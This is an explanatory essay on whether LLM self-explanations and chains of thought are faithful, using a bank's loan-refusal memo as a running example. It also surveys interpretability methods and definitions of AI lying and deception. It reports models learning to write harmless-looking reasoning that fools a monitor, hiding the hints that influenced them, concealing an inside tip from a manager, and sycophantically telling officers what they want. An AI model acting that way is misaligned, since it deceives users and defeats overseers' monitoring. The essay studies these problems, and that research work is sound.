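DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for acknowledgement. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied different scoring methods to the same 10,276 chains and concluded that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model. One method, which first checked for phrases such as "the professor believes" and accepted any match,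 counted 97.3% of the chains with a professor's hint as faithful. The stricter judge, which checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, counted 53.9%. The stricter standard is closer to what Regulation B requires, because a passing mention of debt doesn't identify it as a principal reason.

By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong, since the prompt asked the model to select one option and a short answer has little room for an explanation. The gap still matters to a bank, because the officer reads the memo and may never see the chain of thought. Several suppliers now show customers only a summary of it.

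These tests work only if the model follows the planted hints. Anthropic had relied on tests of this kind, but in its published description of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it stated that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Newer models from several companies still follow planted hints, although less often when the hint is wrong, so the tests still have some use. They can't show how faithful a model's reasoning is when there is no planted hint.

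### Whether explanations help to predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid hints altogether. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In their test, a model answers a question about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model sees that answer and predicts what the first will say about a similar person who differs in one or two facts. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is

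gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer correctly predicts the loan model's advice on 80 of 100 altered files, and on 86 after reading the memos. Reading the memos removed 6 of the 20 mistakes, a gain of 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the memos misled the observer.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. This is good evidence that self-explanations are informative, and the result held when the observer saw the chain of thought instead of the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a related test with both human and LLM readers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

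Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observer models to a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of taking no active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

Such failures didn't generally look like attempts to hide prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes from census records, their explanations were more likely to mislead about education and occupation than about sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly struggled to describe how they used the facts most relevant to the task. This is only mildly reassuring for lenders, because they have to report those facts.

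They also tested whether a model explains itself better than an outsider could, by replacing each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude 4.5 models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with the substitutes. So roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from what another capable model could work out from the question and the answer. By that measure, the memo's "unstable income" is mostly an informed guess at why a model would refuse this file, plus a little inside knowledge.

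The study covers yes-or-no questions about short lists of facts, none of them about loan approval, and its score is an average. A bank can't use it to determine whether the explanation in one applicant's file is misleading.

### The argument that chain of thought is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They think this is a mistake, and their argument has four premises:

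1. An explanation deserves trust only if its steps are sound, if they influenced the answer, and if it discloses all the relevant causes.
2. Chains of thought often fail these requirements. The hint tests show causes that the text leaves out. In other cases, a model writes that a triangle's longest side is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment, so the written steps can't be what produced the answer.
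3. The failures have a structural cause. An LLM computes along many paths at once, some of them redundant, and a sequential text can follow only one.
4. Bigger models and better training haven't fixed this. In one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning, which is a big improvement but still leaves 41% unmentioned.

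The paper concludes that nobody should treat a chain of thought as sufficient for interpreting a model without further checks. This is more moderate than its title, since it recommends that people keep using chains of thought for communication and add tests of whether the steps affect the answer.

The third premise is the weakest. Much of the evidence for it comes from small models, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. It also proves less than it seems to, because a memo could omit a billion of the model's operations and still correctly give the debt as the reason for the decision.

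Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the evidence for the second premise. They argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since text has to compress the computation. For some models, more than half of the chains that failed a hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Models also disclosed hints more often when allowed to generate more text, as much as 90% of the time in some settings.

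*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a forum post, suggests why the omissions occur. The sentences in a chain of thought mostly help the model reach an answer, and mentioning an influence may not help with that. A hint can still sway each step where the evidence is balanced. In the loan case, the high debt might lead the model to interpret each gap in the applicant's income more negatively. The remarks about income would then have contributed to the refusal, although the memo never mentioned how the debt had influenced them.

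This defence works for researchers who want to know whether reasoning text is worthless, but it doesn't help the bank much because a lender must give its principal reasons. A notice that omits the debt breaks that rule whether the memo counts as unfaithful or merely incomplete.

### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave the most influential reply to the hint tests. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model can act on a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in the text. If a hint takes several steps to work out, the model has to use the scratchpad, and the steps should be visible there.

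METR tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. It replaced multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess, with hard mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. It then supplied one of 131 clues, ranging from a plain statement of the answer to a sum hidden in a programmer's notes. A correct answer meant the model had almost certainly used the clue. METR sorted the clues by difficulty, based on how well the model could solve each one without writing any reasoning.

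Among 21,272 runs with clues that the model could not solve without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the earlier tests, because a chain of reasoning passes if it correctly works through the sum in the clue, even if it attributes the numbers to a dream. Under the stricter standard, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even with hard clues.

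METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written reasoning. In later experiments on models from other developers, the clues that went unmentioned were also mostly easy ones.

METR set out to test whether reading chains of thought can reveal complicated misbehaviour, and its results support doing so. They are less reassuring about loan decisions. A model may well have to write something down to total the repayments in six months of statements, so the text would probably show that it did so. But it can react to a foreign name, a postcode or the word "contract" without writing anything down. The influences that most worry a supervisor are therefore among the least likely to appear in the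 text.

The detector probably also had an advantage that a bank would lack. When a model solves a very hard problem without a proper derivation, the missing steps are suspicious. A refusal memo has no missing steps to notice, because the file already contains several respectable reasons for refusing.

### Training models to report their reasons

Developers could try to train models to explain their reasoning more accurately. Barez and colleagues report that Tanneru and colleagues tried penalising inconsistent reasoning, but this only partly worked, and models often went back to plausible but inaccurate explanations on complex problems. Training can also backfire. When Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor, the models learned to write harmless-looking text while still carrying out harmful strategies.

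More encouragingly, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations may become more faithful over the later stages of training in Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. They also point to several projects that trained models to report internal information more accurately, and suggest that the same training might improve explanations. Their score could serve as a training target, although a model might then learn to write explanations that help LLM observers in particular.

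Another option is to make the explanation part of the computation. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which an LLM turns a problem into a short program, and ordinary software runs it to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the software got from the inputs to the answer. The method works only for problems that can be written as a program, and it doesn't explain why the LLM wrote that program. The same limits apply when a bank uses an LLM to fill in a scorecard, which shows how the entries produce the score but not why the LLM chose them.

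### Whether models can observe their own workings

A model's explanation of its own output is at best an informed guess unless the model has some access to its own internal states, which researchers call introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four conditions for introspection, following Jack Lindsey's definition. The model's report of a state must be accurate. It must depend on that state, so that changing the state would change the report. The model must not simply infer the state from text it has already written. And the report must draw on some internal representation of the state, rather than translate the state directly into words. A model that confirms income was the problem by rereading its own memo fails the third condition.

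The evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The results suggested that the model had information about itself that an observer couldn't get from its behaviour alone. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

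Lindsey tested introspection more directly by adding the activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model while it was working, and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model that was guessing would also report concepts when none had been added.

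Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large open models. The models could often detect that something had changed without being able to tell what, and they tended to name a common, concrete word such as "apple". A bank's model might similarly detect that something unusual had affected its advice and still name the wrong factor.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an even wider gap between a model's internal state and what it reports. The researchers added activations associated with pain, which changed the model's behaviour and could still be read at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, the model reported the state more often than in control runs in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. A model can therefore leave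 out information that affects its output when asked about it, even if it can be trained to name that information.

### What a bank can say on the strength of a stated reason

The bank shouldn't give "unstable income" as a reason in the applicant's notice merely because the memo does. If lowering the debt turns the refusal into an approval in 19 of 20 runs, and steadying the income changes nothing, the bank has decent grounds for naming debt. Those grounds come from the altered files, so they would be the same if the memo had given no reason. Telling the applicant that "our system's report cited unstable income" would be true, but it wouldn't explain the refusal.

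The memo is still useful for deciding what to test, since the model's stated reasons are possible causes that take little effort to collect. The real cause may not be among them, so the bank should also test the standard factors in its lending policy and anything that should not affect the decision, such as the applicant's name.

An officer can also use the memo to find facts worth checking, such as the debt. Those facts may then become the officer's own reason for refusing the loan, but only if the officer would have been willing to approve it had they looked better.

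A supervisor could reasonably accept a claim about test results. For example, the bank might report that it took 200 refusals, corrected the problem each memo named, and saw the recommendation change in 130. It should add that some of the other 70 may have had more than one reason sufficient for refusal, and say how many it checked for that. It could also report how often the model's reasoning mentioned planted influences, such as an earlier refusal, and which scoring rule it used, since the choice of rule alone can move the result from 54% to 97%. These figures apply only to the model version and prompt tested.

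The bank should not tell a supervisor that the chain of thought is a record of how the model reached its decision. It can keep the text as evidence of what the model wrote, and search it for signs of particular problems. But a memo that never mentions the applicant's ethnicity is very weak evidence that ethnicity played no part in the decision. The bank would learn more by changing the name on the file and running the model again.

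## Explanations drawn from the model's internal workings

Changing the name on a loan file can show that the name affects the model's recommendation, but not how, such as whether the model inferred the applicant's sex or nationality from it. Researchers try to find out by studying activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes the file and produces the recommendation. They have traced step by step how models produce some short answers, and they can test a suspected cause by altering it inside the model. So far, these methods take too much work and leave too much out to explain an ordinary loan refusal.

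### Directions and features

One token's activations at one layer form a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Mathematically the list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in this space. To find a direction for late payments, a researcher could average the activations over many files with a late payment, do the same for files without one, and subtract. The strength of the concept in a new file is then

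strength = *x*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + …

where *x* is the activation and *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1. With only two dimensions, an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give a strength of 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a strength of zero. If the researcher makes this change while the model is running and "refuse" turns into "approve", something along that direction was contributing to the refusal. It may not have been the late payment itself, because files with late payments also tend to have low balances, and the direction may have picked those up too.

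This method works only for concepts that the researcher thought of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that looks for directions without being told what to find. It learns a large dictionary of directions, often called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

*x̂* = *b* + *h*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, each *h* is its strength (zero for most), and *b* is a fixed offset. In a common version, training minimises

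‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features used, weighted by *λ*. If *λ* is 0.5, two features with a total strength of 4 and an error of 1 give a loss of 3, while five features with a total strength of 10 and an error of 0.2 give a loss of 5.2. Training favours the description with fewer features, even though it loses more of the original.

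Neither term requires the features to make sense to a human. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a person or another model has to label each feature afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. A label can predict these texts well and still name something merely correlated with what the feature does. For example, a feature labelled "unstable income" might really respond to contract work, even when the pay is the same every month.

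### Tracing one answer

Features show what a model represents at one point in the computation. To see how one leads to another, researchers at Anthropic draw attribution graphs, a method they set out in *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, as follows:

1. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to do the work of the model's neurons. This gave them a "replacement model" with more readable parts.
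2. For each prompt, they added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement and the original.
3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next token, and dropped the weak links.
4. They grouped features with related meanings by hand.
5. They changed some of these groups in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

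For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. A more direct shortcut also contributed. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

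Changing the activations showed that the model worked out the state first, because the prompt still said Dallas. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt would have produced the same answer without showing this.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the model's correct answer to 36 + 59. The graph has two parallel paths. One is approximate, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum "near 92". The other deals only with last digits. One of its features acts like an entry in an addition table, responding when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

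The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is how schools teach addition. When the researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before.

The model may have learned to do sums and to explain them separately. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text, and to do them through adjustments to its parameters, which no text describes. The explanation is therefore plausible but unfaithful, and checking the arithmetic could not have revealed this.

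The last-digit feature was also active in unexpected contexts, which allowed a good causal check. For example, it was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so the model had to add 36 to 59 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature's label is correct.

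This example covers one small model from 2024 doing one kind of sum, so it isn't evidence that most explanations are false. But the explanation in a loan memo could be false in the same way.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only "a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". The prompts were mostly short, and a longer input, such as six months of bank statements, would probably be harder to analyze.

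The methods paper on circuit tracing gives no single figure for how much of the model's computation remains unexplained. One indication is how often the replacement model, without its error nodes, would choose the same next token as the original. The best version did so on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the paper. Error nodes make up the difference between the two models, but nobody can interpret them, so they only measure what the replacement model misses.

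The graphs also take the attention patterns directly from the original model, so they can't show why the model used one part of the text and not another. In one example, about opposites in French, a crucial step worked by changing attention, and the graph left it out. This would be a serious gap in the loan case, where the bank wants to know why one late payment in a long file counted for so much.

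Changing the activations also has limits. To make the model give a synonym where the prompt asked for an opposite, the researchers had to apply six times the normal activation, and a model in that state may not behave as it does on real text. Their technique also guarantees some of the predicted effects on intermediate features, so they rightly treat changes in the final output as the best evidence. If the debt and the income would each be enough for a refusal, suppressing only one of them does not change the decision, just as when the bank edits the file.

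### Setbacks, and a return to neurons

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations and need far less compute. The team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders as a result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at several tasks, including detecting when a model relies on an accidental correlation.

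These results show that someone who knows what to look for, and has labelled examples of it, can do as well or better with a simpler tool than a sparse autoencoder. A bank that wants to know whether debt affected a decision is in that position. The results don't show that the features are meaningless, and sparse autoencoders may still be better at finding causes that nobody suspected.

The two best-known teams have since lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), DeepMind's team reported that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team has made a similar move and now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning,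 which makes it more important to study their internal workings.

Some researchers had begun to doubt that the dictionaries were necessary. A neuron is one of the small computing units in a layer, and early work on language models found that most neurons responded to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a model has more concepts than neurons and has to pack several into each. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things turn out to have started with one concept and spread to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy",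 grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain either string. The estimate is preliminary, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on what counts as one job.

Two sets of experiments followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also from Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the specialised neurons that another Qwen model was using at each step. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it pushed the model towards "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once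 in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

Others are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes the Stanford researcher Chris Potts as calling Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. His estimate is also a rough judgement, but it covers the whole computation, and a model could have neurons that are individually easy to interpret and still be beyond anyone's understanding.

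The number of neurons is a more concrete problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Many of these neurons presumably handle grammar and other routine work. A bank would still have to find the ones that pushed a memo towards "refuse", and Shone and Dunlap found that changing what a model states as fact usually takes many neurons at once.

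### Descriptions of activations in words

Several newer methods turn activations into text without labelling. The oldest and simplest, the logit lens, treats an activation from a middle layer as though it came from the last one and lists the tokens it would make most likely. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more elaborate version, the Jacobian lens, which surfaces concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It averages many gradients, some of them very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that discarding the noisiest groups of gradients gave better readings of the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, although they present this as an early result.

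An activation oracle is a copy of the model with extra training to answer questions about activations. A researcher could feed it the activations from the loan file and ask, "Is the applicant a contract worker?" *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that training one for an 8-billion-parameter model took about a million examples but only 10 hours on a single high-end chip. Accuracy is a bigger problem than training time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested whether oracles could name which of 20 secret words a model was hiding. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from a layer three-quarters of the way through, but only 6% of the time with activations from halfway through, where guessing would give 5%. A bank would have no list of right answers to use in choosing a layer.

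An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and studies concepts that further training makes an oracle miss.

Natural language autoencoders don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Their score is

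fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 100 and the rebuilt activations give an error of 30, the score is 0.7. Scores on three Claude models were about 0.6 to 0.8, so the rebuilt activations lost about 20% to 40% of the variation. Each autoencoder also read only one layer.

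Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model seemed to represent that it was being tested without saying so in its output. The descriptions also led the team to a fault in the training data, a set of translated prompts paired with untranslated answers, which had caused an early version of the model to treat some English speakers as Russian.

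*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions also make verifiably false claims about the text the model has read, at a rate that doesn't fall with more training. Šekrst and Geld think the score itself is the problem, because a description passes if it lets the second copy identify the activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that training doesn't require a description to rule out other accounts of the same activation.

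Some causal evidence supports the method. When the model was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to read "mouse", converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model. The line ended in "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests connect an activation to the output, but argue that they don't settle whether the activation is a belief, an instruction or something else. This matters less for lending than for research on machine minds, because a bank only has to know that debt affected the decision, however the model represented the debt.

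The objection about identification is more serious for a bank. The describing copy first learns from summaries of the text that came before each activation. Given a loan file with uneven income, it might well write "unstable income" based on the file's contents, whether or not the income affected the recommendation.

Feng (2026) offers a partial remedy in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. Feng's model takes a direction in the original model's residual stream and writes texts meant to activate it strongly. Anyone with access to the original model can check the texts by running them through it. The texts activated 89% of a set of sparse autoencoder features that Feng's model had not seen in training, but a reader still has to work out what the texts have in common.

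### What a bank could use

All these methods need the model's activations, so a bank that rents an LLM through an ordinary commercial service can't use them and has to rely on what the supplier discloses. A bank that runs an open model has more options, such as *circuit-tracer*, a free software package that draws attribution graphs and lets the user change features. The package works only with models for which someone has already trained the replacement parts.

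Labour is the next obstacle, as Šekrst and Geld say that each attribution graph takes a great deal of human effort. Even at one hour per file, a bank with 20,000 applications a year would need about eleven full-time analysts, and if the success rate stayed at a quarter, three-quarters of their graphs would be of little use. Each graph also explains only one token. The bank could choose "refuse" as that token, but if the model had written a chain of thought first, the graph might mainly show that "refuse" followed from a sentence such as "the risk is too high". The analyst would then have to trace that sentence as well. Oracles and autoencoders are much faster, but they are subject to the errors described above.

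The bank would then have to turn the result into a reason for the applicant. Suppose suppressing a group of features labelled "heavy repayments" lowers the probability of "refuse" from 57% to 20%, while suppressing "irregular pay" lowers it only to 55%. That supports giving debt as the reason, provided the labels are right. Running the file again with lower repayments would be an easier test and wouldn't depend on the labels. It would also give the applicant a repayment figure to aim for, which suppressing features can't.

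The methods could be more useful for questions that editing a file doesn't answer well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions revealed traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. A loan file might not state the applicant's sex but still contain several proxies for it, and no single edit would remove them all. If the descriptions often mentioned sex, the bank would have reason to suppress the corresponding direction across a few hundred files and see whether the recommendations changed. A supervisor would learn more from that test than from the descriptions, since a model can represent a trait without using it.

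The published case study closest to a regulated decision comes from medicine. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a patient with textbook symptoms and traced how it chose a follow-up question to help with the diagnosis. They call this a proof of concept and stress how simple the case was. Goodfire lists an October 2025 project that put sparse autoencoder probes into production at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, to detect personal data. Detecting personal data is a narrower task than explaining a decision, and the firm can check the answers against the text.

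Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who read that these tools reveal a model's "true thoughts" will treat a description as the model's testimony, and the lack of one as proof that the model did nothing wrong. A bank that shows an examiner such a description should therefore also show the results of changing the activation, including cases where the change had no effect.

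## What makes an output deceptive rather than mistaken

If the bank reruns the model on altered versions of the file and finds that the debt caused the refusal, then the memo's stated reason, "unstable income", is wrong, and a notice that repeats it will mislead the applicant. But the test doesn't show why the memo gave the wrong reason. The model may have made a mistake, or it may have written something that conflicts with what it represents as true. The memo would read the same in both cases, but the bank would need a different remedy for each.

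### Four labels and the evidence for each

| Label | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading output | Leaves the reader with a false belief, whatever the cause | The facts, and what a reader would conclude |
| Hallucination | A false or unsupported statement, with no sign that the model knows better | The facts, and the model's answers to neutral questions |
| Lie | A statement that conflicts with what the model represents as true, in a setting where the reader should believe it | The model's answers to neutral questions, and the setting |
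| Deceptive output | A misleading output that conflicts with what the model represents as true and serves some end in the task | All of the above, and signs that the output depends on that end |

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is intended to make the reader accept it, so a lie can happen to be true. Suppose the model misreads the bank statements, represents the income as steady, and writes "unstable income" only because the prompt requires grounds for refusal. The statement is still a lie, even if the income really is uneven and the officer learns something true.

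A deceptive output can consist entirely of true sentences if the impression they leave conflicts with what the model represents as true. The deception might serve to finish the task or please the user, though the definition doesn't require the model to want anything.

### What a model represents as true

Ren and colleagues count an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it when under no pressure to lie and answers related questions consistently. They ask about each fact three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. If the answers disagree, they treat the model as having "no belief" on the point and therefore as unable to lie about it.

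The bank could do the same with the applicant's file. In a fresh conversation that doesn't mention a refusal, it could ask the model what share of income goes on debt repayments, then how much money the applicant has left each month. If the model answers 45% every time and subtracts the right amount from income, it represents the repayments as 45% of income. Calling the debts "modest" in a memo would conflict with that.

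This test works on a rented model, but each new question changes the model's input, so the answer may not reveal what the model represented earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) demonstrates the problem with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model was told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked for the choice, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. Each model had been in an identical state every time it wrote "DONE", so it could not have made a particular choice by then. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

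Answers to neutral questions are therefore much better evidence about facts in the file than about why the model recommended refusal, because those facts stay in the input. An answer such as "it was really the debt" may be a reason the model made up when questioned.

An internal test examines the activations while the model writes the memo, so it doesn't need a new question. Ren and colleagues cite a model trained on the board game Othello that keeps an internal representation of the board. But someone has to show that a pattern in the activations represents truth rather than something that often accompanies it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes earlier work in which simple classifiers confused lying with negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produced similar activations. The evidence is strongest when the behavioural and internal tests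 agree.

### The case against belief and intent

Some researchers think it is inaccurate to describe these systems in terms of belief and intent. Shkolnikov imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it. Anyone who saw only those runs might call the program deceptive, although the second toss doesn't depend on the first.

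Sampling can have a similar effect in an LLM. Shkolnikov showed the two models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. In most cases the sampling settings ruled out the false answer. In the rest, about one sampled answer in five was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. A bank can allow for this by running the same file repeatedly, since sampling could explain one memo in 20 that calls the debts modest, but not 19.

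Shkolnikov also found evidence that the models were not answering at random. In a simulated trading firm, the models had received an inside tip and had to tell a manager whether they had. They favoured concealment more when the manager didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, whereas random answers would have shown no effect. The effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was worded positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was worded negatively.

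The bank could use this design by telling the model, in half the runs, that the officer has already seen the debt figures. An ordinary writer would be more likely to skip the debt when the officer already knows about it. If the memo omits the debt mainly when the officer doesn't know, that suggests deception.

Shkolnikov's last objection is that even such a result doesn't show whose aim the deception serves. The aim could come from the prompt or from training text in which people conceal things, much as an actor can read out a misleading script that someone else wrote. As far as Shkolnikov knows, no experiment has yet shown a deceptive aim that belongs to the model itself. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to describe a loan model as scheming. But a bank doesn't need to settle whether the model has intentions. It needs to know whether the model had the correct information and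 what made it write something else, and it can test both.

### Hard cases from the loan memo

The memo gives the applicant's average monthly income as $2,400, but the statements show $3,100. If the model also gets the figure wrong when the bank asks for it neutrally, the memo contains a hallucination. If the model answers $3,100 every time, the bank should investigate further, but the bank hasn't yet found deception, because a model may calculate more accurately when it has only one sum to do than when it is writing a whole memo.

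The memo describes the uneven income accurately but omits the decisive fact, the debt. It contains no lie, and Ren and colleagues deliberately leave such omissions out of their benchmark. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts an omission as deceptive only if the model already knew the fact and its report either implied completeness or otherwise called for the fact.

The bank can easily show that the model read the debt figures, but it is much harder to show that the model represented the debt as the cause of its recommendation. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but nothing suggested that it had the true account available and withheld it. Many unfaithful reasons are probably mistakes of this kind, in which the model is wrong about itself. If an earlier call in the chain dropped the twelve-month contract from its summary, the model that wrote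 the memo never received the contract and can't have concealed it.

A model can invent a reason to please the loan officer. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it repeats what a user seems to believe or prefer at the expense of the truth. Moustafa and colleagues note that training on human feedback can encourage this. Suppose the officer's request includes the remark "contract workers are always shaky". The model calls the income adequate in 18 of 20 runs without the remark, and unstable in 17 of 20 runs with it.

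That looks deceptive, but the officer may have persuaded the model, since an experienced lender's opinion is some evidence. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that could change a model's belief for this reason. Later in the same conversation, the bank could ask the model for a confidential assessment that the officer won't see. If the model goes back to "adequate", it was probably giving the officer the answer they wanted. If it repeats "unstable", the remark may have changed its assessment, or the model may just be staying consistent with its memo.

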